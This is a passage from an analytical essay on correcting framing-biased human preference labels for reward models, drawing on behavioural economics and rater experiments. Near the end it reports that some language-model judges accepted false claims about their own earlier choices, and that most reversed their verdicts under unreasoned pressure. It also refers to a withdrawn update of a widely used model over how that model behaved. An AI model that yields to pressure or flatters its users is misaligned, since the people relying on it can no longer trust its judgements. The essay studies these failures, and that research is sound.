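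Modelling the bias works only when the designer knows what the bias is. Chan and colleagues also tested programs that treated systematically irrational people as noisily rational, the assumption behind the Bradley-Terry model. Those programs sometimes did worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their initial guess. For example, a shortsighted person may take a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. A program that assumes noisy rationality will conclude that the person values the small reward about as much as the large one. In many cases, though, assuming the right type of irrationality with the wrong strength still gave better results than assuming random noise, and so did assuming a slightly wrong type of shortsightedness.

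Both studies infer goals from sequences of actions, and Chan and colleagues used only simulated people. Evidence from preference labels is less direct. Horter and colleagues used a bias detector to set beta, and it helped most with the types of bias it detected well. That fits the idea that an approximate model can help a lot, but their experiment provides little evidence about the risk of a wrong one.

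The risk is easier to see when a designer has only tagged labels and takes the size of the push from another dataset. In the tagged labels, A leads by 2.20. With a push of 2, the corrected gap is 0.20 and A still wins, but with a push of 3, it is −0.80 and B wins. Both corrections assume the right type of bias and a plausible strength, and both fit the tagged labels perfectly.

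## Who decides what counts as a reason

When a designer corrects for the tag, how much they assume it swayed the raters can decide whether A or B wins. The raters have no say in that assumption and would probably never learn that anyone had made it. Every way of handling failing labels involves such decisions, but they vary widely in how much they can change the outcome and how easily an outsider can notice them.

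All the treatments depend on distinguishing frames from reasons. *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2023) calls a property of an option motivational if it influences a person's choice, known if the person is aware of it, and relevant if it bears on whether the option is better for that person. A property that is motivational but not relevant is a context property, which is what a designer means by a frame. In the paper's example, a politician wins a vote because he is visible on social media, although his visibility is irrelevant. The fact that he had supporters inflate it is relevant, but the voter doesn't know this.

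The theorist draws up all three lists, as the designer does for a rating task. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev point out that the voter might regard the inflated visibility as ordinary campaigning and deny that it matters. Similarly, a rater might think a confident tone makes advice easier to act on, even though the designer has listed tone as a frame.

### What a rater could see and dispute

The designer makes these decisions under the four treatments:

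| Decision | Where it matters | What a rater sees of it | What a rater could object to | Can it reverse a unanimous verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a frame | All four treatments | One version of the item | The feature is a reason | Only through the treatment that follows |
| The threshold for failing | Discarding | Nothing | The test items differed in substance | No |
| The weights | Downweighting | Nothing | The detector or the majority was wrong | Only if a label can count against the answer it chose |
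| The set of frames and their mix | Averaging | One version of the item | The mix favours one answer | No |
| The bias model and its zero point | Modelling the bias | Nothing | The supposed bias is a reason, or the rater doesn't have it | Yes |

Some of the secrecy is necessary. A rater who knows that a coin flip assigns the tag will probably ignore the tag, and one who knows which items are repeats can try to answer them consistently. But the designer could explain the test afterwards and show raters the items they failed, as long as the next round uses different repeats.

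Letting raters object would also help the designer find faulty tests. A rater who gave different scores to the two PluriHarms prompts about a nuclear reactor could have explained why one seemed more reckless. Another whose scores varied widely within a theme could have shown that its prompts differed in severity.

Averaging gives raters the least to complain about, because every label counts in full. But the mix of versions can decide the winner, as in the tag example. Because the designer hasn't changed anyone's answer, raters would have to know about the mix to see how much it affected the result.

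### When the designer can overrule the raters

If most raters choose A under every frame the designer tries, averaging across frames can't make B the winner, because an average of shares above one half is also above one half. Giving every label on an item the same weight can't make B the winner either, because the weight cancels out.

Discarding is less straightforward. With two displays, let $a$ be the share of raters who always choose A, $b$ the share who always choose B, and $x$ and $y$ the shares who choose A only under the first or only under the second display. If A has a majority under both, then

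$$(a + x) + (a + y) > 1 = a + b + x + y$$

so $a > b$. The consistent raters also favour A, and this holds even without monotonicity.

With three displays, the protection disappears. Suppose 10% of raters always choose B, and the other 90% split equally into three groups, each choosing A under a different pair of displays and B under the third. A then gets 60% under every display, but all the consistent raters prefer B. Dropping raters for their record on other items can also let a minority decide an item, as the changed harm verdicts in PluriHarms suggest. Still, most of the remaining raters always chose the winning answer.

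Weights that depend on the chosen answer can overturn a majority by design. If a detector gives the labels it flags as biased a weight of 0.1 and the others 0.9, it reverses any flagged majority smaller than 90%. It can't reverse a unanimous verdict, because there are no labels for the other answer to weight. Reversing a unanimous verdict requires a method that can count a label as evidence against the answer the rater chose, such as one with a negative beta.

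An explicit model of the bias can favor an option that most raters rejected. Suppose 60% of raters choose A without the tag and 90% choose it with the tag. The designer believes that A's greater length also adds 1 to its log-odds under both displays. Subtracting 1 from the untagged log-odds of 0.41 leaves −0.59, so the model implies that only 36% of raters really prefer A. Yet under monotonicity, meaning that the tag never turns a rater away from A, 60% of raters chose A under both displays.

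The designer can do this only by placing the zero point outside the range of displays the raters saw. If the zero point were between the two displays, the gap would be between 0.41 and 2.20, and A would win. Designers can therefore check any bias model by seeing whether its corrected verdict falls within the range that raters produced under the displays they saw. If it doesn't, it depends on an assumption about a display nobody has tried.

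Similarly, under Lecouteux and Mitrouchev's principle of normative individualism, an option that a person chooses in every context must be better for that person, and an option the person never chooses can't be better. By that standard, at least 60% of the raters prefer A. The designer could reply that two displays don't cover every context, and that a display with a warning about padding might produce a majority for B. That would be a fair reply, but the designer could test it by collecting labels under that display.

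A designer is sometimes right to overrule the majority. Most people get the Linda problem wrong, and a designer who always deferred to them would train the reward model to repeat the mistake. The case for overruling them is strong there because anyone can check the answer using the rules of probability.

### Which decisions an outsider can inspect

Subtracting the effect of a feature such as length has the most power to overrule raters, but it is also the easiest treatment to inspect, because the designer has to write down the feature and the amount subtracted. A critic who thinks length deserves some credit can change the amount from 1 to 0.5 and see that B still wins, but by only 0.09.

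For its style control, LMSYS published separate rankings corrected for different sets of features, so a reader who thinks that lists make answers clearer can use the one corrected only for length.

The rule for discarding labels may be just as easy to read, such as "drop anyone who changes more than six answers out of 20". But it leaves out the most important assumption, that frame-followers have the same preferences as consistent raters. A designer who uses the consistent raters' 75% support for A to represent everyone relies on this assumption, and can do so without stating it. Averaging likewise makes an equal mix of frames the training target, though nobody has argued that the frames deserve equal weight.

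Weights based on a language model's output are only partly open to inspection. Horter and colleagues published the formula that turns a bias score into beta, and anyone can vary its threshold. But the score comes from a model's judgement of each label, and a critic would have to review those judgements one by one.

A critic who can inspect a model still may not be able to test it, because the labels alone can't determine the zero point. The model's builders have to assume one, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that observing the same raters for longer won't remove the need for such assumptions. Writing the assumption down at least lets people argue about it, provided they can see it. A rater can't challenge a model kept inside a company any more easily than a hidden filter.

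### Purifying preferences

Economists have argued for years about whether anyone can recover what people want from choices that depend on framing. The disputed method, preference purification, treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructs what the person would have chosen without them.

The economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker describe a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about health risks, but the answers were inconsistent. They propose fitting a model to the answers with terms for loss aversion and for misjudging probabilities, then replacing those terms with unbiased values. The doctor follows the corrected model. A designer who estimates how framing shifts raters' approval and then removes that effect is doing much the same thing.

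In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this method treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. They illustrate the difficulty with an experiment in which students put a value on a coffee mug. Those choosing between the mug and money gave a median value of $3.12, while those who already had the mug and could sell it gave $7.12. The difference in wording hardly justifies more than doubling the value, but the experiment doesn't show which figure is mistaken.

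Their argument has three main premises. A purified preference must be the same in every context, or it can't settle a conflict between contexts. It must also be the person's own judgement, so its consistency can't come from an external measure such as price or health. Finally, sound reasoning may fail to rank two options. If so, a person who lets the context decide has made no error, and there may be no hidden preference to recover.

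To support the last premise, they imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then suppose he has perfect information, memory, reasoning and self-control. He now knows how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much healthier the fruit is, but he may still have no way to decide which matters more. If he then takes whichever is more prominent, he breaks no rule of reasoning.

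The objection applies most directly to modelling the rater's bias. It also applies to discarding labels if the designer uses the remaining ones to represent what raters who follow the framing want. It doesn't apply to averaging unless the designer presents the average as someone's underlying preference.

It is much weaker for questions with an external standard. Infante and colleagues accept that people who choose the more expensive of two identical energy tariffs have probably made a mistake. A rater who approves a wrong sum because it carries an expert tag has probably made a similar one. A rater who wavers between a blunt answer and a kind one is more like Joe.

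### Hausman's reply and the two Joes

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends a cautious form of purification. He replies that we can sometimes tell what Joe prefers without imagining an agent inside him. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, he prefers fruit. Hausman also suggests experiments that present the options without bias.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer in *‘On the Econ within’* that Joe's regret also depends on the context. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might regret having brought too little money to buy it. Treating the Joe at the mirror as the real one requires a reason to prefer his judgement, and if we ask Joe which of the two is more like him, his answer may also depend on the context.

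They also doubt that an unbiased experiment is available. People sometimes favour one option when choosing directly between two, but put a higher price on the other when they value each separately. Neither method is obviously biased. The same problem arises in PRISM-X, where raters' favourites sometimes changed between ranking and rating.

Hausman's reply still has some force for rating tasks, because it doesn't depend on choices alone. If a rater chooses the tagged answer but writes that it gets the dates wrong, the comment is good evidence that the tag misled them. Infante and colleagues' answer is most convincing when a rater's comments also shift with the framing.

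### Can consistency supply the missing preference?

Another defence of purification doesn't assume an inner agent. It defines rationality by how well a person's attitudes fit together, whatever process produced them. Purified preferences are the ones the person would have if their attitudes were made coherent with as little change as possible. If Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit and knows that he can, then his intention to take the cake conflicts with his other attitudes, and replacing it makes him coherent.

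Giving up the intention to stay healthy would also remove the inconsistency with a single change. The defence allows for such ties and breaks them with general evidence about what is good for people, such as evidence that health usually is. The same problem arises with a rater who chooses A with the tag and B without it, but agrees that the tag is irrelevant. The rater could become consistent by changing either answer, so the designer has to pick one and thereby decides what the rater's preference is.

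*The precision fallacy* (Thoma, 2026) gives a general account of this problem. Thoma grants for the sake of argument that people ought to have precise and consistent preferences. Her other premise is that their actual desires are often vague. Someone choosing a flat, for example, may care about space, the commute and nature without having a fixed way to trade them off. The requirement to be precise doesn't determine which precise preference that person should adopt, so an economist who supplies one has measured something more exact than the person's own attitudes.

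Thoma argues that the analyst's values can enter at this point. Advocates of nudging tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier option, and some methods of correcting choices about risk impose risk neutrality. Someone correcting raters' labels could just as easily assume that the raters really prefer the more cautious answer.

Her argument is relevant to reward models however the designer treats the labels. A reward model gives every answer a number, so it ranks any two answers and can't represent a rater who has no settled preference between them. Equal scores don't solve this, because they mean the answers are equally good. In the tag example, raising A's score by 0.1 from a tie would make A the winner, even though the raters' preferences are too unsettled for such a small change to decide it.

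### Two principles that can't both hold

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev set out the wider conflict in four axioms, which translate into rating terms like this:

| Axiom | Meaning for a rater |
|---|---|
| Normative individualism | An answer is better for the rater only if the rater would choose it under some display, and must be better if the rater would choose it under every display |
| Choice context-independence | The display never changes the rater's choice |
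| Normative context-independence | Which answer is better for the rater doesn't depend on the display |
| Consumer sovereignty | Under each display, the answer the rater chooses is the better one |

If the display never changes choices, the axioms are consistent. A frame-follower violates the second axiom by choosing A with the tag and B without it. Consumer sovereignty then implies that A is better with the tag and B is better without it, but normative context-independence requires the same answer to be better in both cases. The designer has to give up one of these two principles.

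*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents this as an impossibility result, but its conclusion only suggests that there may be no general way to infer true preferences from incoherent choices. The contradiction follows almost immediately from the definitions, so the result is useful mainly because it makes economists say which principle they have dropped.

Bias models keep normative context-independence and give up consumer sovereignty. Discarding does the same if the designer uses the result to represent everyone. Ordinary training does too, though less obviously. A reward model whose input doesn't include the display must give an answer the same score under every display. Training on labels from one display seems to respect every rater's choice only because the data don't include the choices those raters would have made under another display.

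The economist Robert Sugden gives up normative context-independence instead. He values people's freedom to choose and doesn't try to work out what they would choose under better conditions. A designer who took this view might train on labels collected with the same display that users will see, since that is where the answers will matter. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev object that Sugden's approach offers no clear way to distinguish skilful presentation from manipulation. Under his approach, a flattering interface would be as acceptable as a plain one.

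### Correcting only clear mistakes

In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) looks for a way to respect people's own views without treating every choice as final. She takes a person's interests to be their basic desires about features of the options, such as taste or cost. People form an overall preference from these desires when they have to choose, and they can make mistakes doing so.

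She defends a method by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, as Bernheim later interpreted it. An analyst may set aside a choice only if the person misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with the information they had, and if they would otherwise have chosen differently. One option counts as better only if the person never chooses the other in the remaining choices where both are available. If those choices still conflict, it remains indeterminate which option is better.

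This supports discarding labels in narrow cases. A designer could drop a label if the rater rejected B for lacking a source that is plainly there, and would have chosen B after noticing it. Following the expert tag might not be the same kind of mistake. If nobody told the raters that a coin flip assigned the tag, believing it didn't conflict with any information they had. The designer caused the misunderstanding and would have to tell them about the coin flip before treating their choice as this kind of mistake.

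*Permissible preference purification* (Abrahamson, 2024) also argues that whether an economist may correct a context-dependent choice should depend on what in the person's decision-making caused the choice to vary with context. This fits the earlier diagnoses of failing labels, since a misread answer calls for a different response from a preference that the rater is still forming. Applying this test also requires evidence that most preference datasets don't contain.

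It is hard to leave a comparison indeterminate with one reward model, because the model will still score both answers. A designer could train two, one on tagged labels and one on untagged labels, and reward the language model for choosing one answer over another only when both reward models rank that answer higher. Both would rank an accurate answer above a badly wrong one if raters did so under both displays. They rank A and B differently, so training would favor neither. Using two reward models would cost more, and it would leave the language model's starting habits in place wherever the rankings differ.

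### Leaving the labels alone is also a choice

Changing raters' answers in the name of what they really want sounds paternalistic, but how well that objection applies depends on whose interests are at stake. The economists are discussing people's choices about their own lives, while a hired rater usually judges answers meant for someone else, so correcting that rater may be closer to correcting a measurement. The objection is more serious when users rate answers to their own questions. When raters are supposed to represent a wider public, the objection is that the designer has taken away part of the public's say.

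The best defence against the charge is that keeping the labels unchanged doesn't leave the decision to the raters, because the designer chose the interface. In the tag example, that choice moves support for A between 30% and 90%. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler make this argument about the cafeteria. According to Infante and colleagues, the pair call the anti-paternalist position "incoherent" because the director has to put some food at the front and the customers have no firm preferences for her to follow.

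The argument succeeds against anyone who thinks untreated labels are neutral. If the designer put the tag on A and trained on the results, the 2.20 lead reflects the designer's decision as well as the raters' judgement, even if the designer never corrects it.

Correcting the labels could still be worse. If the customers have no settled preferences, the cafeteria director can't justify her display by saying that it gives them what they really want. Infante and colleagues make the related point that Sunstein and Thaler start from choices that depend on context but need underlying preferences that don't depend on context. Every display influences people, so someone must choose one, but that gives no reason to think that a corrected answer is closer to the raters' own view.

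Choosing a display also leaves raters some protection. Under either display, each label records an answer that a rater gave, and the votes of the 30% who always choose A and the 10% who always choose B are counted as cast. The designer's choice determines only how the other 60% vote. A bias model can override the consistent raters as well, as it did when it reduced A's support to 36%.

That protection weakens if the designer can try many displays and keep the one that produces the desired result. If enough raters follow the framing, this gives the designer nearly as much control as changing the labels, while the data still appear to reflect the raters' own decisions. The designer would have less control if they chose the display before seeing any results, or assigned several displays at random and reported the results for each separately.

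A designer cannot justify a display by asking raters whether they are happy with the choices they made under it. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* gives the example of Thomas, who agrees to an operation after his doctor emphasises its benefits, and believes he has chosen well. If he then reads a website with the opposite framing, he may wish he had refused. His approval after the doctor's advice is therefore weak evidence that the advice served his own judgement.

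Instructions are a more open way to exercise the same authority. A designer who thinks that raters overvalue length can tell them to ignore padding, or can subtract the effect of length from their labels later. Both methods might produce much the same reward model, but only raters who receive the instruction know what the designer wants and can object that a longer answer was clearer.

### What developers disclose

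OpenAI's 2025 statements about the withdrawn GPT-4o update describe both deferring to users and overruling them. The company trusted users' reactions over its testers' doubts when it launched the update. It later promised to put more weight on long-term satisfaction, which amounts to deciding that a thumbs-up in the moment can be a poor guide to what users want.

That decision is easy to defend, given how the model behaved. But neither statement gives the weight of user ratings in the reward or a rule for when OpenAI would reduce it. Outsiders can learn which kinds of feedback the company used and what it thinks went wrong, but not how many approvals it would now override. The company's 2026 account of the goblin metaphors does report how often the faulty signal favoured them, though that signal may not have come from human ratings.

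Developers of some public reward models state their rules for overruling labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* states when it reversed a label. Reversal is a strong form of overruling because the new label counts fully for the answer that the original label rejected. The paper's human check measured how often other people agreed with the filter, but not whether the original labellers would have changed their minds.

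Arena discloses more about its corrections than OpenAI does about its reward, because readers can compare Arena's rankings with and without style control. Disclosure is easier for Arena, which can publish two versions of a ranking, while a company usually releases one trained model. A developer could still publish how many comparisons changed winners under its filter, along with a sample of them.

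## Asking the rater to settle the conflict

If a rater chose A when the expert tag was shown and B when it wasn't, the designer can show the rater both displays and both choices and ask which answer should stand. This partly answers the charge of paternalism, because the rater makes the decision. It works only with raters who have judged both versions, so it can't repair old data that has one label per rater.

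A rater who settles on one answer provides an ordinary label. One who finds the answers equally good provides a tie, which the designer can train on with the same loss as Crome's neutral pairs. If a rater can't say which answer is better, the designer should leave out that rater's labels for the pair, since not knowing isn't evidence that the answers are equal. The rater may also stand by both choices, or reverse both and end up with B under the tag and A without it. The designer should leave out these labels too, because in both cases the choice depends on the display, which the reward model doesn't see.

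Suppose 100 raters judge both versions of the tag example, and the 60 frame-followers then see their conflicting choices:

| Rater's final position | Raters | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Chose A both times | 30 | Label for A |
| Chose B both times | 10 | Label for B |
| Settles on A | 6 | Label for A |
| Settles on B | 30 | Label for B |
| Finds the answers equally good | 12 | Tie |
| Can't say, or still chooses differently under the two displays | 12 | Excluded |

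The labels now favour B by 40 to 36, a reward gap of −0.11, or −0.09 if each tie counts as half a vote for A and half for B. Discarding the frame-followers gave A a reward lead of 1.10. The result is still uncertain, because the 12 excluded raters could reverse it. But with ties counted as half-votes, support for A must lie between 42% and 54%, compared with 30% to 90% before the raters were asked to settle the conflict.

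The choice between a tie and an exclusion can matter more than it does here. If all 60 frame-followers found the answers equally good, treating them as ties would give a gap of 0.41, the same as averaging, while excluding them would give 1.10, the same as discarding.

### People who saw their own inconsistent choices

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) tried this procedure with 596 Cornell students, who made 37 hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Many of the choices presented the same gamble in different ways. For example, one screen showed two investment plans as two-stage gambles, and another gave only the overall chance of each outcome. Students chose the same plan 25% of the time on the first screen and 43% of the time on the second.

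The students then saw pairs of their own conflicting choices together and judged whether it made sense to choose differently. Those who thought the choices should match could pick either option, keep both original choices after all, or change both. As a check, the researchers mixed in a random quarter of the pairs on which the student had been consistent.

The main results come from 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later. They revised conflicting choices to make them consistent 46.0% of the time, but changed only 1.9% of the pairs that were already consistent, so being asked was not enough to make them change their answers. By the end of the second session, they showed 8.4% of the possible conflicts, down from 22.4%.

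When students revised a choice, they explained in 45.7% of cases that the original had been a mistake, and in 38.4% that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take both as support for consistency. A designer should separate them, because the first suggests that the procedure recovered an existing preference and the second that it created a new one. When students kept a conflict, they usually explained that the situations were different enough to justify different choices (56.8%) or that some options were equally good (24.9%).

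On average, the students revised their choices towards riskier investments. In a statistical model, fewer errors explained this shift, and the students' taste for risk showed no change. No presentation reliably predicted the students' final choices, and the students didn't move towards the answers they had given on the simpler screens. A designer who treats the plainest display as neutral instead of asking raters may therefore misjudge what they would choose.

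The procedure removed conflicts within a session much more effectively than it made choices stable over time. Students' initial choices in the two sessions matched 68.1% of the time, and their final choices matched 72.2% of the time. Some of the mismatch arose because most students faced different sums of money in the second session, but even among those who faced the same sums, the match rate rose only from 72.5% to 77.7%.

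One supposed frame kept its influence throughout. Students sometimes chose differently depending on whether they had first turned down a safe investment, and the rate of these conflicts was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Some students may have regarded the option they gave up as a reason to choose differently.

### Conflicts with a rule people had accepted

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked 110 people, mostly students, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One rule was that someone who picks an option out of three should still pick it when one of the other two is removed. Participants could let a rule choose for them or make the choice themselves, with real money at stake. About 85% of participants accepted each of six standard rules, while about 10% accepted reversed versions that prescribed the opposite choice.

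Participants then chose between lotteries and saw where their choices broke a rule they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. The researchers repeated the procedure online with 500 people from the recruitment site Prolific, using a rule that economists call independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in equal proportions, shouldn't change which one a person prefers. People resolved the conflicts as follows:

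| Response | Standard rules, laboratory | Reversed rules, laboratory | Independence, online | Reversed independence, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% | 31% | 31% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% | 24% | 22% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% | 40% | 41% |
| Made another change | 3% | 11% | 5% | 6% |
| Number of conflicts | 468 | 124 | 471 | 216 |

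In the laboratory, people tended to keep the standard rules and drop the reversed ones, which made no sense. Online, people who had accepted a reversed rule changed their choices to fit it just as often as those who had accepted a standard one. Nielsen and Rehbeck link the online results to lower attention and understanding. This is worrying for rating tasks, which often use online workers, because a rater who makes two answers agree may only be doing what the screen suggests.

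Leaving a conflict unresolved isn't always a considered decision either. The most popular rule, accepted by 90% of laboratory participants, was to choose a lottery that has a better chance of exceeding any given prize. Anyone who wants more money has little reason to break this rule, yet participants left 49% of the conflicts between it and their choices unresolved. Fatigue may partly explain this. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts to review, participants left 33% unresolved at the first opportunity for a given rule and 65% at the last.

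Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. For only two of the six rules, they found robust evidence that people revised more readily for the standard rule than for its reversal. These were the rule about the disappearing option and transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Their own online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the disappearing option, with smaller effects. They suggest that people may fail to recognise a conflict with a complicated rule even when someone points it out.

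### From lotteries to text

Neither experiment involved judging text, so the 46% and 47% are poor forecasts of how many raters would revise. In a lottery, anyone can check that two presentations contain the same sums and probabilities. Comparisons with and without the expert tag are almost as easy to check, because the wording of both answers stays the same. It is harder to check that two wordings of a question mean the same thing, as the PluriHarms reactor prompts showed.

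The students were also choosing for themselves, after training and with up to two hours. A rater judges an answer for someone else, often for a fixed payment per item, and has to reread both answers to reconsider properly. So I shouldn't expect a tired rater to match the students, though raters do have one advantage, since text can contain errors that a second reading exposes.

A rater who missed a wrong date the first time may well correct the label when asked again, and the designer can check that the correction is right. If the choice is between a blunt answer and a kind one, a second reading may only make the rater think of a different consideration.

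### Raters who defend the other answer

People can also give reasons for a choice they never made. Wu, whose label-corruption experiment was described earlier, tested this with 50 raters from Prolific. Each rater compared 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF and explained ten of the choices. For four of those ten, the page asking for an explanation showed only the rejected reply, under a heading that presented it as the rater's choice.

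Raters reported the swap in only 18 of 200 cases, which leaves 91% undetected, and 39 of the 50 raters reported none of their four. Their explanations fell into these groups:

| Explanation | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that this isn't the selected reply | 18 | 9.0% |
| Draws on the reply the rater had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Draws on the swapped reply | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to trace to either reply | 71 | 35.5% |

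One rater first chose a reply that connected Lucifer's name with the planet Venus. After the swap, the same rater praised the other reply as specific and accurate because it called Lucifer the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun.

Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly defended the swapped text. More drew on the original choice, so some raters probably remembered what they had liked without noticing, or without mentioning, that the text had changed. Nine raters who had reported nothing described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, and some raters may have seen no point in objecting. The 91% is therefore best read as the share of swaps that raters didn't report.

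The experiment also doesn't show that raters would have changed their labels, because Wu didn't ask them to choose again. Earlier studies that Wu cites suggest some would. In one, false feedback about which face people had preferred influenced their later choices. In another, secretly reversing people's answers to a political survey shifted their voting intentions.

A designer who asks raters to settle a conflict should show both answers in full and make sure the record of their earlier choices is correct. A rater's fluent explanation is weak evidence that they held the preference before seeing the page.

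### Asking a language model instead

A designer could use a language model as the judge instead, but some models accept choices they didn't make. Wu tested 15 models on 200 pairs of replies. After each model chose a reply and explained why, the next message calmly stated that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

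This was an easy test of memory, because the model's first answer was still in the conversation. When the first answer contained a choice without an explanation, four models accepted the false attribution significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six models still caught nearly every error.

Explicit pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, the message described the model's choice correctly but added that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the 13 models with usable results, the median model changed its verdict in 91.4% of trials, even though the message gave no reason to think the other reply was better.

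Wu also reports that models accepted false attributions more often when their first preference was weak. But the study counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human label, and that is a doubtful measure of strength. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and newer or larger ones may resist pressure better. Even so, a designer who lets a model settle conflicts should check whether its verdict changes when the message hints at the opposite answer. Using a model also means that the rater no longer decides, which was the main attraction of this treatment.

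### What a second answer can certify

If a rater settles on B after seeing both displays together, the designer has a good reason to use the label, because the rater had more information than before. The choice doesn't establish that the rater preferred B all along, and a rater with a non-attitude had no earlier preference.

Benjamin and colleagues assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what people would want after full deliberation and without errors. They acknowledge that they haven't validated this, and suggest checking whether people's later real-life decisions match their revised choices. A designer could ask some raters again weeks later, without reminding them of their verdicts. Agreement would show that the verdict lasted, but it wouldn't rule out a bias that operates under both displays.

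Other checks may contradict the rater's second answer, and each other. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of identifying choices that people could improve: finding specific misconceptions, measuring confidence, and looking for the same pattern in a related task where it is objectively a mistake. In experiments on decisions involving risk, the three methods identified different choices. A rater's confidence in a second answer therefore can't replace a test on questions with known answers.

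### When the confrontation becomes a frame

Showing a rater two conflicting answers may suggest that the rater should be consistent. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both main approaches to these experiments as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching". Adding arguments doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the designer's selection of arguments can influence the verdict. Benjamin and colleagues review experiments that gave people arguments for and against a rule, and participants often found the arguments against it more persuasive.

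Small details in how the conflict is presented may matter too. Benjamin and colleagues told students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another. They later recommended replacing "but" with "and", because "but" suggests an error. They also worried that using the same letters for matching options had encouraged students to make their choices match.

The designer must also decide whether to tell the rater that a coin toss assigned the expert tag. Doing so gives the rater a good reason to ignore the tag, but it may also hint at which answer the designer expects. The fairest compromise seems to be to mention the coin toss without saying that the tag misled anyone.

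The order of the two displays can be tested like any other frame. Suppose the 36 raters who settled in the earlier example saw the untagged display first, and 6 of them chose A. If 18 of 36 similar raters choose A when the tagged display comes first, the labels favour A by 48 to 28, a gap of 0.54. The winner then depends on which display raters see first. Randomising the order reveals this problem, but it doesn't show which verdict to trust.

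Showing both versions from the start doesn't avoid framing either. In two earlier experiments that Benjamin and colleagues describe, some people saw a risky choice worded in terms of lives saved, some in terms of lives lost, and some saw both wordings. The share who took the risk in the third group fell between the shares in the other two. That may reflect a more balanced judgement, or the effects of the two wordings may have offset each other.

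### Delay, abstention and cost

The two original judgements should ideally be days apart, for the same reason as in averaging. The request to settle a conflict can come straight after the second judgement, since the rater needs to see both answers again anyway. Including some pairs without a conflict shows how often raters change their answers just because they are asked. Benjamin and colleagues also suggest asking people whether they want to change a revised choice back.

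Raters need a way to abstain, preferably from the first judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers, because people without an opinion often answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Raters may also abstain to save effort, so the designer should pay the same for every response and watch for raters who abstain on easy items.

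Raters should be given "equally good" and "I don't know" as separate options. In the retirement study, some students refused to rank options they had chosen between inconsistently. Only 15.0% of their explanations were that the options were equally good, while 45.6% were that they didn't know what they preferred. Recording every refusal as a tie would have misdescribed most of them.

Suppose one judgement costs 50 cents, and settling a conflict costs $1 because the rater has to review two displays. Each rater's two judgements then cost $1 per item. If 60% of raters have a conflict to settle, and a quarter of the others review their consistent choices as a check, also for $1, the average rises to $1.70, more than three times the cost of one judgement. If 22.4% of raters have a conflict, the initial rate in the retirement study, the average is about $1.42.

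A designer can save money by asking only where the answer could change the winner. If 60% of raters choose A without the tag and 90% choose it with the tag, then under monotonicity A would keep its majority even if every frame-follower settled on B. If the shares are 30% and 90%, the frame-followers decide the winner, so the extra question is much more useful.
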